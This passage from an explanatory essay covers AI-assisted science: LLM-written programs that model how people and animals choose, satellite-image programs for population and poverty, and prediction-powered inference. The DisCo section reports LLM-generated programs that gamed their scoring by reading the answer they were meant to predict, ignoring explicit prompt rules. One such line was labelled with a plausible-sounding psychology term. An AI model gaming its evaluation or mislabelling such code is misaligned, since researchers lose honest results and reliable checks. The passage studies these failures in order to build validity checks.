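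Yoon and colleagues rely on the search transcripts, which show Claude noticing the repeats while reading the DNA. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during those 21.5 hours, but they can't settle what the model had learned in training or what the scientists already suspected when they chose reverse transcriptases as the subject. Four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, as Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could establish that Mestre saw the pattern first, but not that anyone used the drafts.

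Who had the idea affects what other people can infer from the finding, though not whether the enzyme works. If two groups independently picked out the same pattern among billions of proteins, that is some reason to think it stands out. If one group's notes reached the other, there was only one independent judgement. A laboratory deciding whether to pay for a similar search also needs to know whether Claude would have found the pattern without an expert's help. There was the same doubt about the Automated Mathematician.

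King and colleagues stored more than 10,000 linked units of Adam's research, so a reader can trace a single cloudiness reading back through the well, the supplement and the gene to the hypothesis it was meant to test. The catalogue, *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"*, lists a separate file for each gene and gives the date of a later correction to how the records fit together. Such records were easier to keep for Adam because its hypotheses came from a fixed procedure and a frozen database. A language model has no comparable list of where its ideas come from, so the people who run it would need to record the prompts, what they already knew, and any unpublished work the model could have had access to.

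### More hypotheses than experiments

In a survey of 637 researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Adam's experiments illustrate how easily a backlog can form. Its 20 hypotheses involved 90 pairings of a gene with a supplement. At one plate per pairing, testing them would produce more than 8,600 growth curves, each of which could take five days. The equation search LLM-SR scored about 10,000 candidates in a single run. Testing that many hypotheses about yeast, at Adam's average of 4.5 plates per hypothesis, would take 45,000 plates.

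Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, see testing as the main difference between biomedicine and fields such as mathematics. When a computer can check candidates exactly and at almost no cost, it is worth generating huge numbers of them and keeping those that pass. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so a system meant to learn from its results gets feedback that is rare, late and noisy. The BCY1 experiment is an example of partly informative feedback. Its result matched the prediction exactly, and a search that treated this as success would have learned to propose similar hypotheses.

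When there are too many hypotheses to test, someone has to choose among them before there is any experimental evidence. In Anthropic's search, agents cut thousands of candidates to 19 reports, largely by judging which looked interesting. Such a filter can save a lot of laboratory time, but nobody can tell how good it is from only the candidates that passed. A laboratory could find out by also testing a few that the filter rejected, though this would use scarce experiments on ideas that nobody expects to work.

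Zitnik and colleagues propose that scientists choose the experiments while AI reviews the hypotheses as results come in and keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. That record should include failures and untested hypotheses. Otherwise, an untested guess in a database can look much like an established fact, and the next search may start from it, as Adam's search started from the gene labels it was given.

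## Programs that model how people and animals choose

King and colleagues could purify a protein and check whether it did the job Adam had proposed for its gene, but psychologists can't isolate the quantities in a model of choice, such as how much somebody currently expects from an option. They have to infer these quantities from the choices, and different hidden steps can lead to the same choices. Several groups now have language models write models of choice as short programs, some of which scored better because they broke the rules of the experiment.

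### A model with two numbers

In a bandit task, named after the slot machine, a person or an animal chooses repeatedly among a few options and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. Zorowitz and colleagues collected data from 386 people on a version with three options. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other two 20%, and the best option changed every 15 trials. Psychologists call such a change a reversal.

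The standard model gives each option a value, which stands for the payoff the person expects from it. After each choice, the model moves the value of the chosen option part of the way towards the actual result, and then turns the values into probabilities for the next choice:

```python
def next_choice(values, choice, reward, rate=0.5, beta=3):
    values[choice] += rate * (reward - values[choice])
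    weights = np.exp(beta * values)
    return weights / weights.sum()
```

The learning rate, `rate`, is the fraction of the gap that the value moves. `beta` controls how closely choices follow the values. If `beta` is 0, the model chooses at random, and if it is large, the model almost always picks the option with the highest value. Researchers fit both parameters separately for each person.

Suppose all values start at 0, and somebody chooses A and wins, chooses A again and gets nothing, and then chooses B and wins:

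| Trial | Choice and result | Probability the model gave this choice | Value of A afterwards | Value of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, reward | 33% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | A, no reward | 69% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | B, reward | 24% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

On the fourth trial, the model assigns a probability of 59% to B, 28% to A and 13% to C. To score the model, researchers multiply the probabilities it gave to the choices the person made. Here the product is 0.056, which corresponds to an average (geometric mean) of 38% per choice, compared with 33% for guessing.

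### Models of people, rats and flies

Researchers used to write and refine such models by hand. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) automated this work with CogFunSearch, an adaptation of FunSearch, the program that built cap sets. They used existing data from people pressing one of four keys to earn points, rats poking their noses into one of two ports, and fruit flies choosing between two odours in a Y-shaped maze.

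In CogFunSearch, the language model writes a function that takes the last choice, the last reward and a memory, and returns probabilities for the next choice. The function also determines what to keep in the memory. As in LLM-SR, a separate optimiser then fits the parameters. The researchers kept half of the subjects out of the search and used them to test the results.

For each species, the programs predicted choices better than the best human-written model. These models were hard to beat. The rat model, for example, combined three learning systems with only seven parameters, and its designers had developed it by fitting much more flexible models and then simplifying them.

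A neural network is another useful comparison because its accuracy shows roughly how much predictable structure the data contain. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the project that covered only rats, found that a simple neural network still predicted significantly better than the programs, so the programs were missing something about how rats choose. The programs were also better when the prompt described the data and suggested using reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes the standard model. If a program written from that prompt contains a learning rate, it is partly because of the suggestion.

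CogFunSearch selected programs mainly for accuracy, so there was little pressure to keep them short. But it produced programs with many different balances of accuracy and simplicity, so a researcher could choose one that was slightly less accurate but easier to understand.

The researchers also had the programs generate choices and checked whether these showed the same patterns as the real ones. This is a harder test than predicting the next choice, because a program that predicts one choice at a time always gets the subject's real history, which can hide its faults. For example, if an animal tends to stay with one option for long stretches, a program that always repeats the last choice would predict most trials correctly, but it would never switch when generating its own choices.

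### Searching for simplicity as well

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, made simplicity an explicit goal. Their system, DataDIVER, uses AlphaEvolve in two stages. It first looks for the programs that predict best, whatever their length. It then simplifies them, rejecting any version whose accuracy falls below a fixed minimum. DataDIVER measures complexity with Halstead effort, which uses the number of variables and operations to estimate how hard a program is to understand.

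The researchers used five datasets, adding one from monkeys and one from a second rat experiment to the earlier three. For each dataset, they set three minimums for how much of the improvement over the best hand-written model had to be kept. The lowest was half and the highest was 90%.

Without the second stage, the programs predicted about as well as neural networks on average, which programs from earlier language-model searches had not done. But they had almost 13 times the Halstead effort, a measure of code complexity, of the hand-written models. The simplest programs had about 60% of the hand-written models' effort. The researchers found these easy to understand, but often couldn't fully understand the programs with the highest floor. Of the 58 programs the team evaluated, 54 predicted the choices of new subjects significantly better than the hand-written models. The most accurate programs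 improved on those models by 5.8 percentage points in average probability per choice on the human data, but by only 0.5 to 1.4 points on the other four datasets.

Reading the programs was not always enough to understand them. In the programs that modeled people, the value of the chosen key seemed to move gradually towards the latest reward, as in the standard model. The researchers then had a computer delete or simplify one operation at a time and measure the loss in accuracy. These tests showed that the program could just replace the old value with the latest reward. The values of the other keys did drift gradually, towards the average of recent rewards.

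Together, these rules unexpectedly predict that the latest reward from a choice encourages people to repeat it, while earlier rewards encourage them to switch. Suppose somebody presses the same key three times and earns 80, 30 and then 50 points. In the standard model, the 80 points still add to the key's value and encourage the person to press it again. In the new program, the key is worth 50, and the 80 points now only make the other keys look better. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the human data, where rewards from up to ten trials earlier favoured a switch.

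Two of the human programs led to a second prediction. Many models include perseveration, a tendency to repeat a choice regardless of the reward. In these two programs, perseveration for a key could drop to zero as soon as the person pressed a different one. After a long run of presses on one key and a single switch, people should therefore be less likely to go back than standard models predict. In the data, the chance of going back rose with the length of the run up to five presses and then fell. In simulations with the hand-written model, it mostly kept rising.

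Both patterns are real features of the data that the older model missed, and the researchers looked for them because of what they had read in the programs. But the search had selected those programs for fitting this same experiment, so the patterns are weaker evidence for the mechanisms than results from a new experiment would be. The researchers also built a combined program by hand and chose its forgetting rule partly because it reproduced the second pattern, so the program's reproducing it is no further evidence. Kasenberg and colleagues describe their programs as candidate hypotheses that may not match how the brain works.

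A system called AUTOCOG went further by testing a prediction on new people. According to *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), its language models generate arguments for competing theories, design experiments to distinguish between them, and run these experiments on human participants. AUTOCOG found that people's choices become less sensitive to a cue's value as that value increases. The researchers confirmed this in a preregistered study, recording the prediction before they collected the data.

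### Four rules for a fair prediction

None of this helps if a program gets its accuracy by using information it shouldn't have. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built DisCo, a language-model search that tests every program for this before scoring it. Its Validator applies four validity checks.

First, the same input must always give the same output. Some programs drew a random number while calculating a probability, so their predictions changed between runs, and their scores could change too. This variation adds to the selection effect.

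The second check is that a program may not use the choice it is predicting. This sounds too obvious to need a test, but the program receives the full list of choices in order to learn from the earlier ones, and it can easily read one entry too many. In simplified form, one program did this:

```python
values[choice[t]] += optimism
probs[t] = softmax(beta * values)
```

Here `choice[t]` is the choice the person made on trial `t`, and `softmax` turns values into probabilities as the standard model does. The program raises the value of the option the person is about to choose, then predicts that choice. If two options have equal values, `beta` is 5 and `optimism` is 1, the program gives the correct choice a probability of 99.3%. In a comment, the language model had labelled this line an optimism bias, a recognized idea in psychology. Someone who read the comment but overlooked the index `t`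 could easily mistake the line for a finding.

The third check is that predictions must not depend on later data. The Validator picks trials at random, corrupts the data after them, and confirms that the predictions for those trials stay the same. This is a good test because it works however the code is written, although it could miss a program that only rarely looks ahead.

The fourth check forbids negative positions in a list. A program may look up the previous choice as `choice[t-1]`. On the first trial, `t` is 0, so this becomes `choice[-1]`, which in Python means the last item in the list. The program then uses the person's final choice to predict the first one.

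The prompts told the language model not to use random numbers, read the current choice or look up negative positions. It did all three anyway, so the checks were still needed.

A program can also pass all four checks and still make little sense. In the same study's two-step planning task, each first choice leads to one of two situations, usually the same one, and the person then chooses between two options that depend on the situation. In the best program that DisCo found without starting from a hand-written model, two stored numbers represent the values of the second-step actions. But when the program updates the first choice, it looks these numbers up by situation instead of by action. Situations and actions are both numbered 0 and 1, so the program runs without an error. It also uses the same two values in both situations, although the options are different. Runs that started without a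 hand-written model still scored between 229 and 249, better than the two hand-written models' 255 and 258 (lower is better).

### What the scores look like without the checks

DisCo's score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, and lower is better:

BIC = *k* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*)

*L* is the likelihood, the probability the model gave to all the actual choices together. *k* is the number of parameters, and *n* is the number of observations. Each extra parameter makes the score worse unless it improves the predictions enough. DisCo fits the parameters to the first half of each person's trials and calculates the BIC on the second half.

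In the planning task, the second half has 100 trials with two choices each. Guessing gives every choice a probability of 50%, which results in a BIC of 277. A score of 221 means the model gave the actual choices an average probability of about 60%.

Kwon and colleagues tested what the Validator contributes by switching it off. They did the same with the Cleaner, a component that removes unnecessary parameters. Each version ran five times from the hand-written "model-free" program, which learns only from rewards and does not plan ahead. Each run generated 200 candidates with the language model Qwen2.5-32B, and the final scores come from people who took no part in the search:

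| Validator | Cleaner | BIC (mean ± standard deviation) | Accepted candidates with changing output | Accepted candidates that use the observed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 221.16 ± 1.75 | 0% | 0% |
| On | Off | 218.07 ± 3.22 | 0% | 0% |
| Off | On | 199.41 ± 38.05 | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| Off | Off | 158.35 ± 65.54 | 17.8% | 2.5% |

Judged by score alone, the version without safeguards is the best by a wide margin. Its five runs scored 208, 37, 210, 194 and 143, where lower is better. A program that scores 37 must give people's actual choices an average probability of at least 91%, while valid programs give them about 60%. Such a program almost certainly had access to the answers, although the researchers report rule-breaking only as a share of all accepted candidates, not for each winner.

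Testing on new people did not expose the problem, because the scoring code gives the program their choices too, and a program that copies choices works just as well on new data. A held-out test protects against overfitting, but only a validity check can detect this copying.

No accepted candidate in any version used future data, and negative positions were very rare. The Cleaner made little difference to the score as long as the Validator was on. Breaking the rules did not always improve the score. When the search started from a "hybrid" model, which combines learning from rewards with planning, and used neither safeguard, 6.7% of accepted candidates had changing output and 2.1% used the observed choice. The average score was still an unremarkable 224.52, so although a suspiciously good score is a reason to look for a broken rule, an ordinary score doesn't rule one out.

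The researchers also compared the fitted parameters with people's ages and estimated IQs. In all five hybrid runs with both safeguards, people who relied more on planning tended to be younger and have higher IQs, in line with earlier research. In one run with only the Validator off, which scored 173, the link with planning was missing and the link between `beta` and IQ had the opposite sign from the other runs. Outside measurements like these can help expose a bad program because the search was not optimizing for them.

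### When the language model writes the scoring code

*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar system, GeCCo. A language model receives a description of the task and some of the data, then proposes three cognitive models at a time. The system fits them to data from other participants and includes the best one in the next prompt. In four areas of psychology, the resulting models matched or beat the best ones in the literature.

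In GeCCo, the language model writes a function that returns the likelihood, so it writes part of the code that scores its own work. In DisCo, the language model writes only the code for the choice probabilities, and a fixed function calculates the likelihood.

An error in the likelihood can make a bad model look excellent. Suppose a program for the three-option task gives every option a probability of 80%. The probabilities add up to 240%, but the program is scored as if it had predicted each choice with 80% probability, whatever the person chooses. Over 45 trials, its BIC would be 20, which is better than the 76 of the standard model with two learning rates. A simple check that the probabilities add up to 100% would reject the program.

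Kwon and colleagues ran both systems on the planning and reversal tasks and on a memory task, in which people say whether they have seen a word before. DisCo ended with a valid model in all five runs on each task, and GeCCo in three of five. Some of GeCCo's invalid final models used the responses they were supposed to predict, and others calculated the likelihood incorrectly. Among its roughly 1,000 candidates for the planning task, 105 used the observed choice and 56 used future data. The check for future data is therefore worth having, even though it wasn't needed for DisCo's candidates.

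GeCCo may do better with a stronger language model. Kwon and colleagues gave both systems the same 32-billion-parameter model, while Rmus and colleagues had used models with at least 70 billion.

The scores of the valid models are harder to compare, because the two systems handle the data differently during the search. GeCCo fits and scores its candidates on each person's whole sequence of trials instead of splitting it in half. The researchers therefore compared the final models both ways:

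| Task | DisCo, split | GeCCo, split | DisCo, whole sequence | GeCCo, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 221.3 | 231.7 | 384.9 | 384.6 |
| Reversal learning | 74.5 | 80.6 | 125.0 | 125.4 |
| Memory | 56.0 | 837.9 | 89.9 | 76.9 |

(Scores in the last two columns are mostly higher because they cover twice as many trials.)

When models are fitted to the first half of a sequence and tested on the second, DisCo predicts better than GeCCo on every task. On whole sequences, the two are nearly equal on planning and reversal learning, and GeCCo does better on memory. GeCCo's memory models adjust to a person's previous answers, so they can follow a particular sequence closely, but on the second half they did far worse than guessing, which would score about 69. DisCo's advantage in prediction therefore depends largely on the test, unlike its advantage in producing valid models.

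### Parameters that do the same job

Psychologists often care about a model's parameters as much as its predictions. If a low learning rate means that a person learns slowly, the rate describes that person and may be related to age or illness. This only works if researchers can determine the rate from the person's choices.

Different parameter values don't always predict different choices. Suppose a modeller adds a parameter for how much a person enjoys rewards and multiplies every reward by it. Doubling the enjoyment doubles all the values, and halving `beta` cancels the effect exactly. Somebody with an enjoyment of 2 and a `beta` of 3 therefore makes the same choices as somebody with an enjoyment of 1 and a `beta` of 6. No amount of data from this task could distinguish the two people, just as no measurement in the materials benchmark could separate heat from stretch.

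The Cleaner looks for such cases in the fitted parameter values. If two parameters have a correlation above 0.9 across people, or a parameter hardly varies from person to person, it prompts the language model to merge or remove parameters. The shorter program replaces the original if its score is about as good.

This filter is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the remaining parameters are identifiable. Two separate traits can also be correlated in real people, for instance if fast learners choose more consistently. A more direct test is to simulate people with known parameters, fit the model to their choices and check whether the fit recovers the same values.

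The names of parameters can also mislead. Three of the five hybrid runs with both safeguards ended with the same score, 221.83, and the same correlations between their main parameters and age and IQ. Each also had a parameter called *γ* (gamma) that was weakly correlated with a questionnaire on obsessive-compulsive symptoms, at −0.12 in two runs and +0.12 in the third. The most likely explanation is that in some programs *γ* was the share of a value that people remember and in others the share they forget, since DisCo's published programs use the name both ways. A reader who compared only the names would think that the runs contradicted each other.

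### Two learning rates, or one and a poor memory

Two readable programs for the reversal task have different psychological meanings. The hand-written model has one learning rate for results that are better than expected and another for results that are worse. If the second rate is higher, psychologists may conclude that the person is especially sensitive to losses or missed rewards. DisCo's best program from this starting point has a single learning rate and an extra rule that slightly shrinks the value of every unchosen option on each trial. In this account, people differ in how quickly they forget.

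The three trials from the start of this section show how hard it can be to tell forgetting from a higher learning rate for disappointments. A was worth 0.50 after the first trial and 0.25 after the disappointing second one. If the person forgets 40% of the value of unchosen options on each trial, A drops to 0.15 on the third trial, when the person chooses B. If the person instead forgets nothing but has a learning rate of 0.7 for disappointments, A falls from 0.50 to 0.15 on the second trial and stays there. Either way, A is worth 0.15 and B 0.50 before the fourth trial, so both models make the same prediction.

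The two models differed before the third trial, when A was worth 0.25 in one and 0.15 in the other. Such differences add up over many trials, so the data may contain some evidence about which model is better. DisCo's forgetting program scored 70.27 and the model with two learning rates scored 76.06, which appears to clearly favor forgetting.

But DisCo also searched from a starting point without any learning, and the best program it found there, which had one learning rate and no forgetting, scored 70.57. Most of the improvement over the hand-written model therefore came with dropping the second learning rate, and adding forgetting improved the score by only 0.3.

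That small difference understates how much forgetting helps with prediction. An extra parameter adds about 3.8 to the BIC for 45 trials, so the forgetting rule must have improved the fit by about 4.1. This improvement raises the average probability per choice from 49.7% to 52.0% on trials not used to fit the parameters. Whether it justifies the extra parameter depends on how much one values simplicity. Only one of the five runs from the hand-written model reached 70.27, while the others ended between about 75 and 77.

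Kwon and colleagues point out, but don't test, a prediction that could separate the two accounts. After a reversal, people who forget should be slower to choose the newly best option the longer they have left it alone. Suppose a person values A at 0.50 when they stop choosing it, and their value for B has since dropped to 0.25. With two learning rates, the model gives a 59% probability of choosing A, however long the person has ignored it. With 40% forgetting per trial, the probability is 44% after one trial of ignoring A and 26% after five.

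This would be difficult to test on existing data because people usually avoid an option for a long time after it disappoints them, so one would have to compare options that had the same value when the person left them. An experimenter could instead block an option for either one or five trials, chosen at random, and measure how readily people return to it. Making people alternate between the other two options in the meantime would prevent a habit of choosing either one.

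Habit, or perseveration, is a third possible explanation. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* warns that a model without perseveration can seem to reveal unequal learning rates that aren't there. People may also work out that the best option changes from time to time. Somebody who expected a switch every 15 trials might become more willing to try a neglected option as time passed, which is the opposite of what forgetting predicts. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* compares several of these explanations for mice whose best option switches in blocks. Models in which the mice infer a switch, and some of the more complex learning models, explained their choices better than simple models such as those with unequal learning rates.

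Unequal learning rates and forgetting can also occur together. The best program that Rmus and colleagues found for a different bandit task had two learning rates and a forgetting rule for the unchosen option.

Automated searches can produce different programs that no behavioural data can separate. Brain recordings might help tell them apart, so in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring programs to predict neural signals as well as behaviour. For example, if people forget an option's value while choosing something else, a neural signal that tracks that value should fade during that time.

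Which program is right matters a great deal if a clinic uses the parameters as markers of a disorder, even though it may hardly matter for predicting the next choice. Suppose depressed patients in a study react normally to disappointment but forget unchosen options quickly. A researcher who fits two learning rates could conclude that they overreact to losses, and might recommend a therapy for a problem they don't have. In a drug trial, an improvement in memory could then look like an improvement in mood. Conversely, if the patients overreact to losses and the researcher fits the forgetting model, the overreaction may be mistaken for forgetting, and the patients may be sent for memory tests.

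Neither model is ready for such use. Kwon and colleagues compared the parameters from the reversal task with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, worry and other traits. In the five runs with both safeguards, the only significant link was a weak one between `beta` and a scale of behavioural inhibition, and the forgetting program had none. Even a significant link would need careful interpretation. Zorowitz and colleagues, who collected the data, used them to show that inattentive participants can create false associations between symptoms and task behaviour. Someone who clicks through both the task and the questionnaire without paying attention may appear to have an unusual learning rate and an unusual number of symptoms.

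## Programs that read satellite images to estimate population and poverty

The models of choice took only a few numbers as input on each trial, but a satellite image has thousands of pixels, and no short formula for their colours could tell a block of flats from a car park. A program that reads such images needs a primitive that recognises what they show, in practice a neural network. In *DiSciPLE*, Mall, Phoo and colleagues (2025) used a language-model search to write Python programs that call such a network. They wanted the programs to predict population, poverty and plant growth well and to help people understand why some places are more crowded than others.

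Good predictions would be useful even without the understanding, because censuses and household surveys are expensive and infrequent. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poverty Mapping* that the data are often sparsest where deprivation is worst.

### Four maps and a weighted sum

This is one of the programs from the paper, with shorter names and some lines merged:

```python
def estimator(im):
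    plants = larger(segment(im, "forest"), segment(im, "trees"))
    water = distance_to(segment(im, "lake"))
    road = distance_to(segment(im, "highway"))
    buildings = larger(segment(im, "residential building"),
                       segment(im, "commercial area"))
    return water, road, plants, buildings
```

The input, `im`, is a satellite image in which each pixel covers 10 metres of ground. The function `segment` takes the image and a phrase and returns a mask, which is a grid with a 1 wherever it finds what the phrase names and a 0 everywhere else. `segment` uses a network called GRAFT, which accepts any phrase.

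The first line inside the function gets the network's maps of forest and trees and keeps the larger value at each pixel, so `plants` is 1 where the network finds either. The next line finds lakes and computes each pixel's distance to the nearest one, and the line after that does the same for highways. `buildings` combines homes and commercial areas in the same way as `plants`. The program then returns all four maps.

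A linear regression, rather than the program itself, supplies the formula for population. It fits a weight for each map, and a constant, so that the estimates match known figures as closely as possible. Suppose the weights are 3,000 people per square kilometre for buildings, −200 for plants, −20 for each pixel of distance to a road and −1 for each pixel of distance to water, with a constant of 400. A pixel with a building and no plants, 5 pixels from a road and 100 from water, then has an estimated density of 3,000 + 400 − 100 − 100 = 3,200 people per square kilometre.

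The search ran for 15 generations of 100 programs each, with a small version of Llama 3 as the language model. Mall and colleagues added two components to the usual loop. A critic sorts the images by land type, scores the program on each type, and prompts the language model for a new version that also works on the types where the program scored poorly. A simplifier deletes code that doesn't affect the returned maps and drops any map whose weight is less than 5% of the largest weight.

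That last rule makes sense only if the maps are on a common scale. In the example, 5% of the largest weight is 150, so the simplifier would drop the distance to a road, even though moving 100 pixels away from a road changes the estimate by 2,000. Simplifying still helped on the population task, where the critic lowered the error only from 0.291 to 0.287 and the simplifier then lowered it to 0.261. The researchers think that shorter programs keep the language model from focusing on irrelevant features.

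### How well the programs predict

Mall and colleagues compared their best programs with two neural networks trained directly on the images, a small one and a large one. The table shows the better of the two each time (lower is better):

| Task | Program | Best network | Program, unseen regions | Best network, unseen regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density | 0.261 | 0.397 | 0.381 | 0.446 |
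| Household wealth | 1.077 | 1.170 | 1.134 | 1.284 |
| Plant biomass | 24.79 | 21.15 | 31.10 | 35.27 |

The wealth and biomass figures are average absolute errors. The population figures are average squared differences between the logarithms of the predicted and true densities. Always guessing the average gives a population error of 0.67. If the logarithms are to base 10, as on the paper's maps, the program was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.4 and the network by a factor of 3.0. For a district with 1,000 people, the program might therefore estimate 420 or 2,400.

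The last two columns come from an out-of-distribution test on the westernmost third of the locations. For biomass, the researchers ran the search on data from Massachusetts and Maine and the test on data from Washington State. The large network did better in New England, but the program did better in Washington. Mall and colleagues suggest that a readable program has less room to memorise details of the training area.

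But the networks learned from at most 4,000 locations, which is very little for a neural network. The results are therefore good evidence for using such programs where data are scarce, but weaker evidence where they are plentiful. The population figures also come entirely from the United States, even for the unseen regions, and the countries that most need population estimates may look quite different in satellite images.

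The programs' advantage almost disappeared on 34 further indicators, such as median age and how people travel to work. Their average error was 0.816 standard deviations, compared with 0.825 for a simple linear model of land types and 0.858 for always guessing the average. In unseen regions, the linear model's error was only 0.002 higher than the programs'.

Mall and colleagues also report that their method beat a human expert at estimating biomass. The expert was one doctoral student, who worked on the problem for about an hour and a half and reached an error of 37.65. The simple linear model had a lower error, 26.33, so the student's result is weak evidence of what experts can do. The researchers acknowledge that an expert would normally spend days on such a program.

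Much of the search's success depended on what the language model already knew about the words it was given. When the researchers gave the primitives meaningless names and removed their descriptions, the population error rose to 0.84, which is worse than guessing the average. When they kept the names but didn't tell the model what it was estimating, the error was 0.45. The presence of homes and highways in a program therefore comes partly from the model's prior knowledge and only partly from the data.

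### What the word "residential" hides

The line of code that requests residential buildings is readable, but the network that identifies them is not. If the network misclassifies a dense settlement of mud-brick houses as bare ground, the mask will contain zeros where there should be ones, and the program will estimate that almost nobody lives there. Reading the code would not reveal this error.

The critic might not help, because it uses the same kind of network to sort the images. It could label the settlement "sandy area", one of its 42 land types, and prompt the language model for a program that works better on sand. The language model might then add a line about sand, which would improve the score but make the explanation worse.

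Some of the phrases given to the network don't name anything visible. One program in *Supplementary Material for “DiSciPLE”* uses the network to mark "poverty" in a satellite image and returns the average of the mask. The search combined it with another program to produce one that also marks "education" and "health". These were intermediate steps and not the best programs, but they show how little a readable name can explain. The network marks some pixels as poverty, and the code doesn't show which ones or why.

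For the population task, the researchers avoided part of this problem by taking the masks from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. The best result in the table therefore shows how well a program does with good masks, rather than with masks predicted by a network. Giving the same masks to the neural networks made little difference, though the researchers first reduced the 45 layers of input to three. To test how much mask quality matters, they eroded the OpenStreetMap masks with a filter three pixels wide and ran a new search. The error rose from 0.263 to 0.371, which eliminated about four-fifths of the program's lead over the large network.

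OpenStreetMap is less complete in some countries than in others, so a program that relies on it and works in Ohio could miss whole villages elsewhere. Research on population mapping also suggests that the input matters a great deal. *Can satellite maps accurately count people where censuses are missing*, from the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, reports that maps of individual buildings consistently gave better results than coarser maps when tested against Colombia's 2018 census.

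One advantage of such a program over an ordinary network is that people can inspect its masks. They could outline the homes in a few hundred images from each region by hand and count how many the masks missed. This would test the primitive separately from the program and quickly reveal any region where the masks miss half the homes. Outsiders can't yet do this easily for the published programs because Mall and colleagues' project page lists the code and data as "Coming Soon!"

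### Roads that follow people

To find out which parts of a program matter, Mall and colleagues removed one operation at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. For population density, "highway" and "residential building" were very important. The test only measures how useful a feature is for prediction, so it doesn't show that highways make places grow.

Suppose a government builds one hectare of road for every 500 residents. Three districts then look like this:

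| District | Road (hectares) | Population |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1,000 |
| B | 4 | 2,000 |
| C | 6 | 3,000 |

A program that multiplies road area by 500 predicts all three populations perfectly. Without road area, the best it can do is predict 2,000 for every district, which is off by 667 people on average. By this test, roads are extremely important.

Suppose the government now builds two more hectares of road in district A. The program predicts that the population will double to 2,000, but it stays at 1,000 because nobody moves in. In this example, districts have more roads because more people live there, so adding a road doesn't add residents. Real roads may well attract some residents, but we can't tell how many from these data. To find out, the government could choose at random which districts get a new road and count the residents a few years later.

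A planner who trusted the program could waste money twice, first by building roads to revive an emptying district, and then by building a school there because the program reported 1,000 new residents.

Removing features can also make an important one look useless. In one example from the supplement, apparently for population, the simplifier drops the distance to the nearest residential building but keeps the distances to non-residential buildings, forests and highways. Homes are clearly relevant to where people live, but the regression probably gave this distance little weight because the others already contained most of the same information.

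### Correcting an average with a small survey

Predictions can still support a sound conclusion, even if nobody understands the program that made them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, combine many predictions with a small number of accurate measurements. For an average, the method is

estimate = mean prediction + mean of (truth − prediction) in the measured sample

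Suppose a program predicts how many people live in each of 10,000 buildings, and its mean prediction is 5.2. Surveyors visit another 100 buildings, chosen at random from the same area, and find an average of 0.6 fewer people per building than the program predicted. The corrected estimate of the mean is therefore 5.2 − 0.6 = 4.6 people per building.

The 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(variance of predictions / 10,000 + variance of errors / 100)

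If the standard deviation is 2 for the predictions and 1.5 for the errors, the margin is 0.30, so the true average probably lies between 4.3 and 4.9. Someone who used the predictions alone would report 5.2 with a margin of 0.04, which looks far more precise but is wrong. If errors are unrelated to predictions, someone who ignored the predictions would have a margin of about 0.49 and would need to visit about 270 buildings to reduce it to 0.30.

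Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this correction on satellite-based predictions of how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. The predictions alone gave a narrow range that missed the true figure. With the correction, the researchers needed 21 measured plots to establish that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 using the measurements alone.

Prediction-powered inference requires no assumptions about how the program works, so the program can be completely opaque. If its predictions are bad enough, however, the corrected estimate can have a wider margin of error than the survey alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the measured sample is small, predictions help only if their variance is less than twice their covariance with the truth. A later version of the method fixes this by giving the predictions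 a weight between 0 and 1, which falls towards 0 when they are uninformative.

### When the correction fails

The surveyed buildings have to be representative of all buildings. Suppose the surveyors only visit buildings near paved roads, where the mean error is −0.6. The remaining 40% of buildings are in remote villages, where the program predicts too few people and the mean error is +1.0. The mean error across all buildings is then 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.04, so the true average is 5.24. The corrected estimate of 4.6 is much less accurate than the original 5.2. Visiting more buildings near roads would narrow the margin of error around 4.6 but wouldn't remove the bias.

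If surveyors know how likely each building was to be sampled, they can give more weight to the kinds they visited less often. This weighting can't correct for villages they had no chance of visiting, which is a serious problem for poverty estimates because few surveys reach the poorest places.

The measured buildings also can't be ones the program learned from, because its errors there are usually smaller than elsewhere. If the mean error on those buildings were −0.1, the estimate would be 5.1 instead of 4.6. In a system like DiSciPLE, this rules out every location that influenced the search, the critic or the final weights. When Song and colleagues reused training data this way with house prices, the margins were too narrow. Where labels are scarce, researchers can split them into several groups and predict each group with a program that learned only from the others.

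Neighbouring places often share errors, so 100 buildings in two villages contain less information than 100 scattered ones. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026) studies how such patterns affect the correction.

### Measuring whether aid worked

Researchers increasingly use satellite maps to judge whether a policy worked, by comparing places that had it with places that did not. Errors in the map then matter if they differ between the two groups:

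measured effect = true effect + (mean overestimate with the policy − mean overestimate without it)

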